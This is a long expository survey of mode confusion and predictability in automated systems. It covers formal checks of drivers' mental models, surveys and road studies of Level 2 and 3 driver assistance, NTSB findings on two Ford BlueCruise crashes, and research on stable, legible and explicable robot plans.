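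The definition yields four causes of mode confusion. The user may have false beliefs about the system, leave out something important when simplifying those beliefs for the task, fail to perceive an event, or lose track of the current mode despite knowing the rules.

Bredereke and Lankenau checked their wheelchair with a program called FDR, which searched about 100,000 states. They had already found one problem while writing the descriptions. The back of the wheelchair swings outwards in a turn, so the chair may brake for an obstacle behind the user's head. FDR then found problems they had not known about. In one, the user wrongly believed that the wheels straightened whenever the chair stopped, a mistake that could make it harder to steer round a nearby object.

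They corrected the modelled user's false belief about the wheels, and dealt with the unseen obstacles by adding the limits of vision to what the modelled user knew. They then used FDR to prove that no further confusions existed. The false belief was easy to correct because the user was Lankenau himself, who knew the wheelchair well and could write his beliefs directly in the program's notation. Correcting the beliefs of everyone who buys a wheelchair would be much harder. The proof applies only to Lankenau, and it stops holding if his mental model changes.

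### When the system learns its threshold

The proof also depends on the machine staying the same. Suppose the driver in the lane-keeping example has discovered Standby, and the maker has given that mode its own icon. The driver's model now has all three modes and the right rule for moving between them. The driver cannot see the camera's scores, but has learned from experience which stretches of road are too worn for the system. A program compares this model with the system and finds no mismatch.

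Now suppose the system learns the score below which it goes to Standby. We call this threshold *θ* and the whole system *M*(*θ*). Last month *θ* was 60. The driver often takes over on roads with faint markings, and the system is designed to respond to such takeovers by going to Standby earlier, so *θ* has risen to 70 this month.

The markings at one bend on the driver's way to work score 65. Last month the car steered round this bend every day. This month it goes to Standby just before it. The driver has forgotten nothing and has pressed the right buttons, but the driver's model, which was correct last month, is now wrong for every score from 60 up to 70. The new icon will help only if the driver is looking at it, and it appears just as the driver needs to steer.

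If *θ* had fallen to 50 instead, the car would have steered on some roads where the driver expected to steer, which is probably less dangerous. Raising *θ* by one point a week for ten weeks creates the same gap as a single jump of ten, unless the driver happens to meet roads that reveal the change along the way.

The earlier proof still holds for *M*(60), but the car is now *M*(70). In Bredereke and Lankenau's classification, the cause of the mode confusion is false knowledge about the system, although that knowledge was true when the driver learned it.

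On the older Boeing 737NG, a pilot who pulled back on the control column stopped the electric motor from trimming the nose further down. On the 737 MAX as originally designed, the same pull did not stop the motor if MCAS was driving it, and the cockpit did not show which system was in control. Barshi and colleagues compared the two aircraft's state machines and identified this difference as a point where a pilot's correct model of the 737NG would fail on the MAX. They did this after the two crashes, but the comparison needed only the two designs, so Boeing's engineers could have made it in advance. Nobody can do the same for a threshold that each car learns separately, unless the maker decides beforehand what the car is allowed to learn.

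In 2015, Eom and Lee noted that developers had already introduced this kind of system in cruise control, using machine learning to set the following distance to suit the driver and the conditions.

### Repeating the check, or covering every threshold at once

Designers could repeat the check whenever the threshold changes. Rushby's searches each took no more than a quarter of a second, so computing time need not be an obstacle for a system this simple. It is harder to know what the driver currently believes. The previous version of the system could stand in for the driver's beliefs, much as Rushby suggested checking a mental model of one Airbus type against another to find out what pilots switching between them should learn. The check would show that the car now behaves differently wherever the markings score between 60 and 70. This is more specific than a score for update compatibility,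 which only gives the share of previously correct cases that still work. But the driver may never have learned the old version properly, and someone would still have to explain the change.

Engineers could also check a whole family of machines at once by letting *θ* take any value the system might learn, say from 50 to 70, instead of fixing it at 60. Rushby's reasoning supports this. If a loosely described system can never reach a bad state, a more tightly described version cannot either, because it can do fewer things.

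Shaikh and Krishnan (2013), in *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, used a similar approach for drivers in a convoy. Because existing research did not establish how time at the wheel and difficult terrain combine to produce fatigue, they wrote several candidate formulas and let the program pick any of them. If the convoy kept a safe distance in every case, its safety did not depend on which formula was right. The program explored only a limited number of steps, so a safe result held only for that many steps.

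For the lane-keeping system, a family check would fail immediately if the driver believed that the threshold was exactly 60. The program could simply pick a threshold of 70 and a road that scores 65. To pass, the driver's model has to be looser as well:

- At a score of 70 or more, the car steers.
- Below 50, it does not.
- In between, it may or may not, so the driver must be ready to steer.

If the maker guarantees that *θ* will stay between 50 and 70, this model remains valid whatever the system learns.

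Researchers disagree about whether such a model is good enough. Degani and Heymann's check requires the user's model and the machine to stay synchronized, and others also treat any divergence as potential confusion. On that view, a driver who cannot predict what the car will do at a score of 65 does not know enough. Bredereke and Lankenau require agreement in one direction only. Users who know they cannot predict what will happen are not surprised by either outcome, so they do not count as confused.

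The one-directional rule makes it possible to prove something lasting about a system that learns, but it makes the driver's job harder. Bredereke and Lankenau accept that keeping track of several possible outcomes can quickly exceed what a person can manage, and they recommend that systems leave as little uncertain as possible. The driver would also have to supervise every road in the middle band as if the car were not steering, which removes much of the system's benefit. A narrower band would be easier for the driver but would leave the system less to learn.

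Even so, a firm limit on *θ* seems more practical for non-expert users, because a maker could turn it into a simple instruction such as "be ready to steer wherever the markings look worn". The instruction would work only if the camera's scores roughly matched drivers' own judgment of the markings. But low sun might reduce the camera's score even where the markings look clear to the driver.

### Unknown mental models and systems without clear modes

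All these methods need a description of the user's mental model, and a realistic description is hard to get. Pradhan and colleagues describe characterising a driver's mental model as a significant challenge. People may tell an interviewer one thing and do another. Two drivers with the same car may also have different mental models, so a proof for one does not apply to the other.

Rushby answers that designers do not need any particular person's mental model and can test a plausible one, based for instance on training materials. He has also argued, in a passage that Bredereke and Lankenau quote, that most reported surprises come from automation so badly designed that no plausible mental model could represent it accurately. This is a good reason to use the method on cockpits, where pilots at least study the materials. The case is weaker for cars, because a model based on the owner's manual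 would include knowledge that many drivers lack. In one survey cited by Pradhan and colleagues, 40% of drivers had not read their manual at all.

Another option is to generate the model from a simulated person. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) used ACT-R, a program that imitates human perception and decision-making in steps of about 50 milliseconds. A learning algorithm queried the simulated driver repeatedly and built a small state machine that approximated its responses. Another program then looked for a strategy that would keep the car safe whatever the modelled driver did. The guarantee holds only if real drivers behave like the model, and the simulated driver was itself too complex for a finite state machine to reproduce exactly. The paper proposes correcting the model whenever the full simulation exposes a failure,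 but the study had not yet applied that step.

State machines also leave out much of what happens between a person and a display. Eom and Lee point out that formal methods cannot detect a vague or badly chosen icon, so designers still need to run experiments with people. In the lane-keeping example, a program would count two shades of green as different outputs, even if drivers could not tell them apart in sunlight.

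A learned planner raises a further difficulty because it may have no short list of modes. The lane-keeping system is easy to analyse because only one number in it changes. If a neural network turned camera images directly into steering commands, its behaviour might shift gradually with the light, the road surface and the traffic, with no clear boundaries between modes. An analyst could still group its behaviour into a few modes, but would have to choose the boundaries and might miss the ones that matter. Researchers have extracted approximate state machines from some neural networks, but a proof about an approximation does not carry over to the network itself. Searching for faults is less affected by this problem, because if a program finds a sequence of inputs that would mislead a user of the approximate machine, engineers can try the same sequence on the real one.

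## How drivers misjudge their car's assistance, and how far experience corrects them

To prove that a car will not confuse its driver, an analyst has to know what the driver believes. Surveys, road trials and crash investigations give some idea of this, and many of the mistakes they reveal are more basic than misjudging when a lane camera will fail. Some owners do not know that their car has a particular function. Others know about it but not whether it is on, or know that it is on but misunderstand what they still have to do themselves.

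### What Levels 2 and 3 leave to the driver

SAE's scale of driving automation runs from Level 0, which has none, to Level 5, at which a car could drive itself anywhere. Adaptive cruise control is Level 1 because it controls speed but not steering. Level 2 systems control both, but the driver must supervise them constantly.

Level 3 automation works under a set of conditions that engineers call the operational design domain. These might include a type of road, a top speed and clear lane markings. While the conditions are met, the driver can stop watching the road.

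Levels 2 and 3 can feel much the same from the driver's seat, since the car steers and keeps its distance in both. Mistaking Level 2 for Level 3 is more dangerous than the reverse, because it leaves nobody watching the road, whereas a driver who makes the opposite mistake only watches it unnecessarily. Novakazi (2025), in *Perception’s Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving*, cites a 2018 survey in which people could tell driver assistance from full automation but had difficulty distinguishing the levels in between.

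Whether a system allows hands-free driving is not a reliable guide to its level either. Some Level 2 systems require hands on the wheel, while others, such as Ford's BlueCruise on certain highways, let drivers take their hands off but require them to keep watching the road.

### Functions that owners do not know they have

The owners in the 2025 survey by Mohammad and colleagues all had cars from model year 2021 or later. According to a Consumer Reports catalogue, all of these cars came with adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance as standard. Yet 17.1% of the 1,487 owners said their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% were wrong about lane keeping.

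The survey also asked owners how confident they were in their answers. For adaptive cruise control, 73% were "very" or "fully" confident, compared with 78% for lane keeping, which they got wrong more often.

Some owners probably knew less than these error rates suggest. Every car in the sample was supposed to have both functions, so anyone who guessed "yes" counted as correct. The volunteers also came from an online panel and were younger than typical buyers of new cars, and Mohammad and colleagues suspect that the wider population of owners would do worse. But the catalogue lists what each model should have, and nobody inspected the cars, so a few of the owners marked wrong may have been right.

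The survey covered only cars with both functions, so it could detect owners who were unaware of a function but not owners who believed in one their car lacked. The second mistake is generally more dangerous, because the owner could wait for help that never comes. An owner who thinks the car has no lane keeping will not rely on it, though a tug at the steering wheel might come as a shock. Mohammad and colleagues cite earlier research in which some drivers' claims about their equipment contradicted their car's specifications.

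Owners of newer cars were right much more often. The researchers' statistical model predicted that about 61% of owners of 2021 cars would be right about lane keeping, compared with more than 90% of owners of 2025 cars. Clearer displays and more standardised equipment might explain the difference. Age and gender made no clear difference to accuracy.

How long an owner had used the car was not clearly related to accuracy either, once the model accounted for the car's age and other factors. But owners who had used their car longer tended to be more confident. The survey compared different owners at one point in time, so it cannot show that years of driving made people overconfident. It does give some reason to doubt that owners discover their car's functions just by keeping the car.

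Using the function seems to matter more. Among owners who were confident and right, the most common explanation was that they had used it. Those who were wrong and unsure were disproportionately likely to say that they had never tried it or had received no information about it. Owners who were confident but wrong were less likely to say that they had used the function or that a dealer had explained it, and more likely to answer "I don't know" when asked for their reasons. Cause and effect could run either way, since nobody deliberately tries a function they think their car doesn't have.

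Few drivers say they are unsure whether they use an assistance function. Mohammad, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2026), in *I don't know if I use it*, re-analysed a survey that asked 838 licensed drivers whether they used three of these functions. A little over 6% said they did not know whether they used adaptive cruise control, compared with 3.7% for lane keeping and 2.6% for lane departure warning, which alerts a driver who is drifting out of the lane. People who drove less than 5,000 km a year, did not own a car or were under 30 were over-represented among the unsure, although each of these groups contained at most a few dozen unsure people.

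Drivers in that survey were most often unsure about adaptive cruise control, while the US owners were most often wrong about lane keeping. The surveys had different respondents and questions, so they can be compared only roughly, but a dealer or researcher who only asks drivers what they are unsure about will probably miss many of their mistakes.

### Misjudging whether the system is on

Researchers found this error before cars could steer themselves. Kim and colleagues describe a 2003 simulator experiment by Furukawa and colleagues in which some participants predicted that adaptive cruise control would not accelerate the car, although the function was active. In 2018, Banks and colleagues reported a road study of partial automation in which drivers failed to engage the system properly and misunderstood whether it was on, despite what the display showed.

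Wilson and colleagues found in 2020 that some drivers of Level 2 cars thought the automation was driving when they themselves were responsible for driving. Some didn't notice when the automation was accidentally switched off, even though a sound accompanied the visual signal.

A second level of automation seems to add to drivers' confusion. Feldhütter and colleagues (2018) found that people made more mode errors when they had to alternate between Levels 2 and 3 than when they had only Level 2.

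Kim and colleagues studied the same combination on a public highway in Gothenburg in September 2022. Their 16 participants already used adaptive cruise control regularly. Each drove a modified Volvo for about 45 minutes at up to 80 km/h, and could drive manually or press a button for Level 2. On certain stretches the display offered Level 3, which the driver started by holding down two buttons. The car had no real Level 3 system, so a second driver hidden in the back seat did the driving, and another hidden researcher controlled the display. Researchers call this method "Wizard of Oz".

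The test leader explained both systems beforehand, much as a dealer might when handing over a new car. The drivers still made several kinds of error:

| Error | Times observed | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Switched Level 2 off by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Tried to start Level 3 where it was not available | 19 | 4 or 15 |
| Took hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Kept hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
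| Were unsure of the mode after Level 3 ended | 3 | 3 |

The number of drivers who tried to start Level 3 too early is four in the paper's text but 15 in its table.

The drivers who switched Level 2 off by accident eventually noticed from the display, but they made the same mistake again. One driver guessed that they might be "pressing something that it does not want me to".

When Level 3 ended, the car went into manual mode. Two of the three drivers this confused had been using Level 2 beforehand and reasonably expected to return to it. But Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which drivers preferred to go straight from Level 3 to manual driving when the car asked them to take over. No single rule would match what every driver expects, so some will have to learn whichever rule the maker chooses.

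The study shows that drivers can make these errors in real traffic soon after an explanation, but 16 people are too few to estimate how often this happens. The drivers were new to the car, and the researchers sat beside and behind them. Some entries in the table may not be mode confusion, since a driver who presses the Level 3 buttons on the wrong stretch may just be finding out when the system works. Volvo Cars facilitated the study and supported one of the researchers.

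It can be hard to establish after a crash whether the driver knew the automation was off. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes a new Ford F-150 pickup that hit a guardrail and rolled over near Toledo, Ohio. The passenger, a Ford engineer whose husband was driving, told Ford that the truck had started drifting out of its lane and that he had tried to turn BlueCruise off, but it would not disengage.

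Ford later said that neither BlueCruise nor cruise control had been active in the 20 seconds before the crash, and that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. The driver told a court that the cruise control had malfunctioned. If Ford's reading of the data is right, the couple blamed a system that was already off. NHTSA declined to comment because its investigation of BlueCruise was still open.

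### Misjudging what the driver still has to do

A driver can know that a system is on and still misunderstand their own duties. In the Gothenburg study, five of the 16 drivers took their hands off the wheel in Level 2, although the test leader had told them they remained responsible at all times. In two of the 11 cases, the driver's hands hovered near the wheel, as if to test what the car would do.

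The other nine cases are harder to interpret. The drivers may have thought they were in Level 3, missed the instruction, or carried over a habit from Level 3 while knowing that the mode had changed. Video of their hands can't show which explanation is right. The three drivers who kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3 made a safer mistake, if it was one. They may have distrusted the car, although one of them reported still trying to work out the difference between the two systems.

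A car that performs well can mislead its driver. In an earlier interview study cited by Kim and colleagues, drivers who had tried a simulated Level 2 system thought it was so capable that they concluded they were not responsible for the driving.

Ford found similar misunderstandings while developing BlueCruise, according to unredacted documents from 2018 and 2019 that it submitted to NHTSA and The Wall Street Journal reviewed. In June 2018, Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system, on a Michigan highway. If Super Cruise's steering failed and the car left its lane, the driver was supposed to steer it back. One in four drivers wrongly believed that Super Cruise would do this. 80% missed the first warning to take the wheel, a flashing green light, but noticed later ones.

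Ford tested its own system on Highway 101 in California in 2019. Sixty percent of drivers wrongly believed that the system would bring the car back into its lane. More than half failed to press the correct button for adaptive cruise control. When Ford simulated an event that required the driver to take over, 10% did not respond to the first prompts.

Ford told the Journal that new users quickly improved, and that nearly all participants in tests before the launch understood the "critical components" of the system after one drive. It also said it had refined the dashboard graphics and warning messages before BlueCruise went on sale in 2021, and that neither customer feedback nor its own research since then had found signs of confusion. General Motors said the 2018 results did not reflect its current system or how familiar customers now were with hands-free driving.

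Ford's early results and its reply could both be accurate. The studies recorded how people handled unfamiliar systems, one of them still in development, and many of their misunderstandings may disappear within an hour. But people who give the right answer straight after a test drive may not remember it a year later, or act on it when the car has steered well for months. How reassuring the reply is also depends on what Ford counted as critical, which should surely include responsibility for steering back into the lane.

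Some evidence suggests that owners differ widely in how they see their role. The NTSB cites a 2024 survey of owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers. The share who were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer. Owners who were more comfortable with this also reported doing more things unrelated to driving. An owner can be comfortable with this without believing that the car can drive itself, so the survey may have measured willingness to take risks as well as misunderstanding.

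The NTSB cites research by Victor and colleagues (2018) on drivers who noticed a hazard ahead but left it to the car because they expected the automation to respond. A system that only checks where the driver is looking cannot prevent a crash that happens this way.

### BlueCruise's two modes

BlueCruise combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring. In the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, it had two modes:

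| | Hands-free | Hands-required |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Mapped highways that Ford has approved, called Blue Zones | Most roads with suitable lane markings |
| How the car checks the driver | A camera tracks the driver's gaze | The camera, plus a sensor for force on the steering wheel |
| Maximum cruising speed | 80 mph | 113 mph |

The dashboard shows different icons for hands-free and hands-required modes. Both are Level 2, so the driver has to watch the road in either. Hands-free mode also needs a subscription, and without one the driver gets only hands-required assistance. Two cars that look the same on the same highway can therefore differ in whether the driver must keep their hands on the wheel.

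If a driver in hands-free mode uses the accelerator to go faster than 80 mph, BlueCruise automatically switches to hands-required mode. This is an indirect mode change, much like the one the accelerator triggered in George McGee's Tesla. The driver wants only more speed but must now also hold the wheel. The Ford, however, keeps steering and can still brake for traffic after the change, and it warns a driver whose hands are off the wheel.

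On the San Antonio crash trip, for example, the car switched several times between manual driving, adaptive cruise control and BlueCruise during a ten-minute recording that ended about five and a half minutes before the crash. Twice, BlueCruise changed from hands-free to hands-required mode and displayed an alert to hold the wheel. Both times, the car detected the driver's hands within two seconds, so he responded promptly to the change in his task, whatever he believed about the system's limits.

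The Ford has other settings that a driver could lose track of. Automatic emergency braking turns on each time the car starts, but the driver can turn it off and still use BlueCruise. BlueCruise also works with or without Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit, so a driver who knows that BlueCruise is on may still not know whether the car will slow down when the speed limit drops.

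### The two BlueCruise crashes

The NTSB's 2026 report covers the San Antonio crash and another in Philadelphia eight days later. Both cars were in hands-free mode and below 80 mph, so the automatic switch to hands-required mode did not contribute to either crash.

In San Antonio, the driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. He got alerts to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 second, and glanced at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds each.

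Those glances were too short for him to recognise a stationary car, but long enough to prevent a warning from the monitoring system. It issued one only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second glance at the road could reset the timer. The system classed him as attentive until the impact, although he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. An attentive driver would have had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds, and the driver of a car ahead had steered around it.

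The Philadelphia crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024. A 23-year-old woman was driving a Mach-E at about 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Her car hit a Hyundai stopped behind a broken-down Toyota, killing the drivers of both stationary cars. The NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes that a driver is impaired. Cannabis may also have affected her.

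The Ford's camera recorded her as looking through the windscreen for the last five seconds, but a still image showed her holding what appeared to be a phone near the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had another person hold a phone there in a similar car, the system classified looking at the phone as looking at the road.

The NTSB blamed distraction and overreliance for both the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes. In Philadelphia, it also blamed misuse of the system and alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis. Speeding contributed to that crash, as did Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting function properly with BlueCruise. The board did not base its findings on mode confusion in either case.

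There is fairly good evidence that neither driver was confused about which mode was active. The San Antonio driver knew that BlueCruise was on. The Philadelphia driver said that her car was in "auto drive", and it had been in hands-free mode for about 86 seconds, so she had no recent mode change to miss. Her phrase is weak evidence that she thought the car was driving itself, because it was only two words from an intoxicated driver after a crash.

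A misunderstanding of the system's limits is harder to rule out. The NTSB interviewed neither driver and inferred overreliance mainly from what they did. It concluded that the San Antonio driver knew the system because he had bought the car new, driven it more than 11,000 miles and shown some knowledge of BlueCruise when he spoke to Ford. He could have done all that without learning that the cruise control ignored stationary vehicles when his car was traveling above 65 mph.

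The board also states that unfamiliarity with the systems' capabilities was not a factor in either crash. That finding is less convincing for the Philadelphia crash, because investigators could not determine how much experience the driver had with the car. But she was drunk, speeding and probably looking at a phone, so understanding BlueCruise better might not have helped her. The board's recommendations therefore focus on monitoring drivers and limiting speed.

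### Which mistakes fade with experience

Drivers tend to stop making mistakes that the car reveals quickly and often. In the Gothenburg study, some drivers were unsure of the mode after Level 3 ended, but only the first time the car asked them to take over. Accidental switch-offs in the study by Wilson and colleagues also happened early in the trials. Ford's account of rapid improvement after one drive fits this pattern.

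To learn from a mistake, drivers need the car to show them its cause as well as the mistake itself. The Gothenburg drivers got no explanation of why Level 2 had switched off, which may be why they repeated the mistake. Kim and colleagues also cite research in which most drivers learned the correct steps through repetition, while some could not complete a task until the test leader helped them. Several other studies they cite found that people's use of assistance systems changed little after a short initial period. If that is typical, a misunderstanding not corrected in the first few weeks could last a long time.

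Rare events are the main difficulty. Suppose each drive has probability *p* of including a situation that exposes a particular false belief. If drives are independent, the chance that the driver has not met that situation after *n* drives is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a mistake shows itself on one drive in five, only about 1% of drivers will have had no chance to learn from it after 20 drives. If the situation that reveals it arises on one drive in 500, about 59% of drivers will not have met it after 260 drives, or six months at ten drives a week. These frequencies are invented, but they illustrate why a driver can become skilled with the controls long before learning the system's limits.

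Drivers may not learn a system's limits even when they meet a situation that could reveal them. A careful driver who sees a stationary car on the highway will brake without waiting for the cruise control, and so stays safe but doesn't learn whether it would have braked. A less careful driver who waits to see what the car does may discover that it won't brake when it is too late to stop.

Ordinary driving can also support a false belief. An owner who has often watched the Ford slow for stationary cars at lower speeds, and for moving traffic on the highway, could reasonably conclude that it would brake for a stationary car at 75 mph. Nothing in daily driving would suggest otherwise. Ford excluded this case because the sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or bridge for a stopped vehicle at long range, and sudden braking for no reason would endanger the traffic behind.

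The same problem applies to the mistake that was so common in Ford's early tests. A driver has to see the system leave the lane to discover that it will not steer back, and a better system leaves the lane less often. Owners who wrongly believe their car lacks a function can also go on believing it, because if they never try the function, they get no evidence that they have it.

Experience can make drivers less watchful even when their beliefs are accurate. The NTSB warns that people learn to trust the automation where it usually works well, such as on a straight road with little traffic, and then stop paying attention. It cites a study in which drivers did more tasks unrelated to driving with a later generation of Level 2 system than with an earlier one from the same manufacturer. The later system could steer for longer without interruption.

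People also become worse at spotting hazards when hazards are rare. In a laboratory study that the NTSB cites, participants watched very short clips of road scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard, and missed sudden and obvious hazards in 57% of trials. A driver who has not had to correct the car for months might be in a similar position, although a short clip is a much harder test than a clear view of the road.

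Some unsafe behaviour continues despite frequent reminders. A 2025 study of everyday driving found that people using a hands-required Level 2 system received a first warning to hold the wheel every 3.2 miles on average. Drivers who get this message many times on a single trip have presumably learned the rule, so more experience or a clearer explanation would probably change their behaviour little.

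Accurate beliefs about the system still seem to help drivers. Mohammad and colleagues cite research in which drivers with better mental models kept safer distances and responded faster in certain situations. In another study they cite, drivers who were misinformed but confident made more lapses and errors on the road. Kim and colleagues also cite several studies in which trained drivers made fewer mode errors than untrained ones. Training is likely to be most useful for limits that owners rarely encounter. Owners can learn which button to press through ordinary driving, but they cannot safely learn that way how a car travelling at 75 mph will respond to a stationary vehicle.

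## When the same request produces different behaviour in different contexts

Users can learn from their mistakes only if they recognise the same situation when it recurs. That is difficult when a planner responds to things they cannot see. A householder might ask a robot to tidy up on two evenings that seem identical and watch it do different things, even though its software has not changed and it has learned nothing in between.

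### How fixed software can look changeable

A planner starts with a goal, a description of the current situation and a list of possible actions, each with a cost. It searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal at a low total cost. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) gives two reasons why a system may have to replace its plan partway through, which planning researchers call replanning. Either the world turns out to differ from the description, or the goal changes. The program can stay the same throughout, because only its inputs have changed.

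*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot whose plans depended on information people couldn't see. The robot stacked heavy and light blocks into towers. The blocks looked the same to people, but the robot could tell them apart by their markers, and its planner gave lifting a heavy block a higher penalty. In one test, the plan with the lowest total penalty left a heavy block on the table and put two light ones on top of it, which took more moves than lifting the heavy one. To anyone who didn't know about the weights, the extra moves would have looked unnecessary. If the experimenters had swapped the markers, the table would have looked the same, but the robot would probably have stacked the blocks differently.

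Such a robot is deterministic given everything its sensors detect, but an observer who sees only the blocks has to treat it as non-deterministic, like the reading lamp with the faulty latch.

The behaviour of a system with a few labelled modes can also depend on context, but a display can show how. For example, BlueCruise switches to hands-required mode above 80 mph. The driver can read the car's speed on the speedometer, and an icon shows the new mode. Many planners instead weigh several quantities against each other, so no single number marks the point at which their behaviour changes.

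Suppose a delivery robot can reach a customer by a street or through a park, and takes whichever route is faster. The street takes 10 minutes, plus 0.1 minutes for every pedestrian on it. The park takes 12 minutes, plus 2 minutes for every millimetre of rain that day, because the path gets muddy. If *p* is the number of pedestrians and *r* the rainfall in millimetres, the robot goes through the park when

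10 + 0.1*p* > 12 + 2*r*, or *p* > 20 + 20*r*.

On a dry day, the robot switches to the park when there are more than 20 pedestrians. After a millimetre of rain, it switches at 40. A shopkeeper who used the robot through a dry month could learn that it avoids the street when more than 20 people are about, but after rain that prediction would be wrong whenever there were between 20 and 40.

A light labelled "park route" would show the shopkeeper where the robot was going but not what would make it go another way. Always displaying the rainfall would not solve this, because which input matters depends on the values of the others. With only five pedestrians on the street, the robot takes the street however hard it rains, but with 30, half a millimetre of rain can change its route.

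Real planners may have many more inputs. Ten inputs with two relevant levels each can combine in 1,024 ways, too many for an owner to learn one at a time. The planner could instead give its reason for each choice, though that would be an explanation rather than a mode indicator.

### Counting the changes in a plan

When a planner has to replace its plan, it can look for a new one that is close to the old. Fox and colleagues call this closeness plan stability. They measure the distance between the two plans by counting the actions that appear in only one of them, so a smaller count means a more stable plan.

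Fox and colleagues compared repairing an existing plan with making a new one from scratch. Repair could be faster and involve fewer revisions, according to a summary of their results in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025). Supervisors would benefit from fewer revisions because they would have less of the plan to check again.

But the count can be a poor guide to what a supervisor needs to know. Suppose a household robot has an evening routine of eight actions:

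1. Vacuum the hall.
2. Vacuum the living room.
3. Load the dishwasher.
4. Start the dishwasher.
5. Unlock the back door.
6. Take out the rubbish.
7. Lock the back door.
8. Return to the charger.

Here are three ways in which the plan might change on a later evening, each because of something the householder does not know about:

| Change to the plan | Hidden input | Count |
|---|---|---|
| The robot sweeps both rooms instead of vacuuming them | A child has gone to bed early | 2 removed + 2 added = 4 |
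| The robot does not lock the back door | The electronic lock has a low battery | 1 removed + 0 added = 1 |
| The robot unlocks the door and takes out the rubbish first, but locks the door only before returning to the charger | The forecast is for rain later | 0 |

The householder would probably not mind the sweeping, which has the highest count. The plan with a count of 1 leaves the back door unlocked all night. In the plan with a count of 0, the door stays unlocked while the robot cleans two rooms and deals with the dishes. The robot could choose this order if its goal requires only that the door is locked by the end, and both orders take equally long.

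The count goes wrong here because it weights every action equally and ignores their order. A designer could give more weight to actions involving a lock, but would have to know in advance which actions matter to the household. Some planning researchers would rather protect commitments that other people depend on, such as a promise to keep the door locked, and let the rest of the plan change freely.

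Another problem is that the count compares the new plan with the old one, not with what the user believes. If the householder has never watched the robot work, keeping to last night's plan won't make tonight's less surprising.

### Choosing plans that people expect

Some robotics researchers have tried to build the observer's expectations into the planner. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out from the motion.

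Moving predictably can conflict with making the goal clear early, as experiments have confirmed. When a robot arm reaches for one of two cups that stand side by side, the most predictable movement is straight towards the cup, but for much of the way an observer cannot tell which cup the robot will take. If the arm swings out to one side, the observer can tell sooner, but the movement is less predictable.

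Exaggerating a robot's movement makes its intent clearer only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) tested movements on novice users and found that legibility increased significantly as long as the movement stayed within a limit on how surprising it could be. Beyond that limit, the movement confused people and made them less confident that they knew what the robot intended. In her thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), Dragan tested predictable and legible motion in a task shared by people and a robot. The results suggest that such motion improved performance and people's trust and comfort.

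Predictable and legible motion both matter in a home. A householder who asks for a particular cup knows the goal and needs predictable motion. Someone who has only said "tidy up" doesn't know which job the robot will do next, so legible motion would be more useful.

Zhang and colleagues applied a similar idea to whole plans. They give the example of a robot that has to darken a bright room. It could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs, and if it had trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs might be the cheapest plan. To avoid such choices, their planner looks for the plan π that minimises

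cost(π) + α × dist(π, π*),

where π* is the plan that the person expects, dist is the distance between the two plans, and α determines how much extra cost is worth accepting to meet the person's expectations.

Suppose the household robot's expected plan takes 43 minutes, and the fastest plan takes 40 but has a distance of 4 from the expected plan. The two score 43 and 40 + 4α, so the robot follows the expected plan if α is greater than 0.75 minutes. If dist were the count from Fox and colleagues, however, no value of α would penalise the plan that leaves the door unlocked while the robot cleans, because that plan would have a distance of 0.

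Zhang and colleagues used a different measure, partly because a robot has no direct access to the plan a person expects. They assumed that people make sense of a plan by connecting each action with a task, such as "collect" or "store". A plan's explicability is the share of its actions that an observer can connect with a task. They trained a statistical model on labelled plans to predict how people would label new ones. People label actions as they see them happen, so this measure can detect actions in an odd order, which a simple count would miss.

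In a test of the method, 13 people recruited on a university campus watched recordings of the robot building towers. Each person labelled two plans for each of eight problems, one that minimised cost and one that also took explicability into account. They could connect 77.8% of the actions in the cost-minimising plans with the task, and 97.3% of those in the explicable plans. They also rated how comprehensible each plan was from 1 to 10, and the average was 6.92 for the cost-minimising plans and 9.65 for the explicable ones.

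In a separate simulation of a rover that collected resources and made observations, taking people's likely expectations into account made the planner only modestly less efficient. Its average plan became between 0% and 12% longer across six sets of problems.

The tower experiment is good evidence that a planner can make its behaviour easier to follow, but the researchers chose problems in which the optimal plan was likely to look strange. The observers also did not supervise the robot or have to decide whether to stop it, and the researchers did not test whether observers would recognise a bad action sooner in an explicable plan.

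Explicable planning might even preserve a false mental model. If the robot lifts a heavy block because people expect it to, they never learn that some blocks are heavy. They would be unprepared for a block too heavy for it to lift. Zhang and colleagues recognise that a robot will sometimes find no plan that is both efficient and explicable, and suggest that it should then explain itself.

### Does unpredictability harm users?

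*Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, 2008) used a modified version of Microsoft Word to test whether people do worse with a system they cannot predict. An extra toolbar showed eight buttons the user might need next, and the selection changed as the user worked. All the buttons also remained in their usual menus.

Twenty-three volunteers had to find and click 60 buttons in each of four conditions. The toolbar contained the right button either 50% or 70% of the time. Its contents either followed a simple rule, showing the eight most recently used buttons, or changed at random. The experimenters could therefore vary accuracy and predictability independently.

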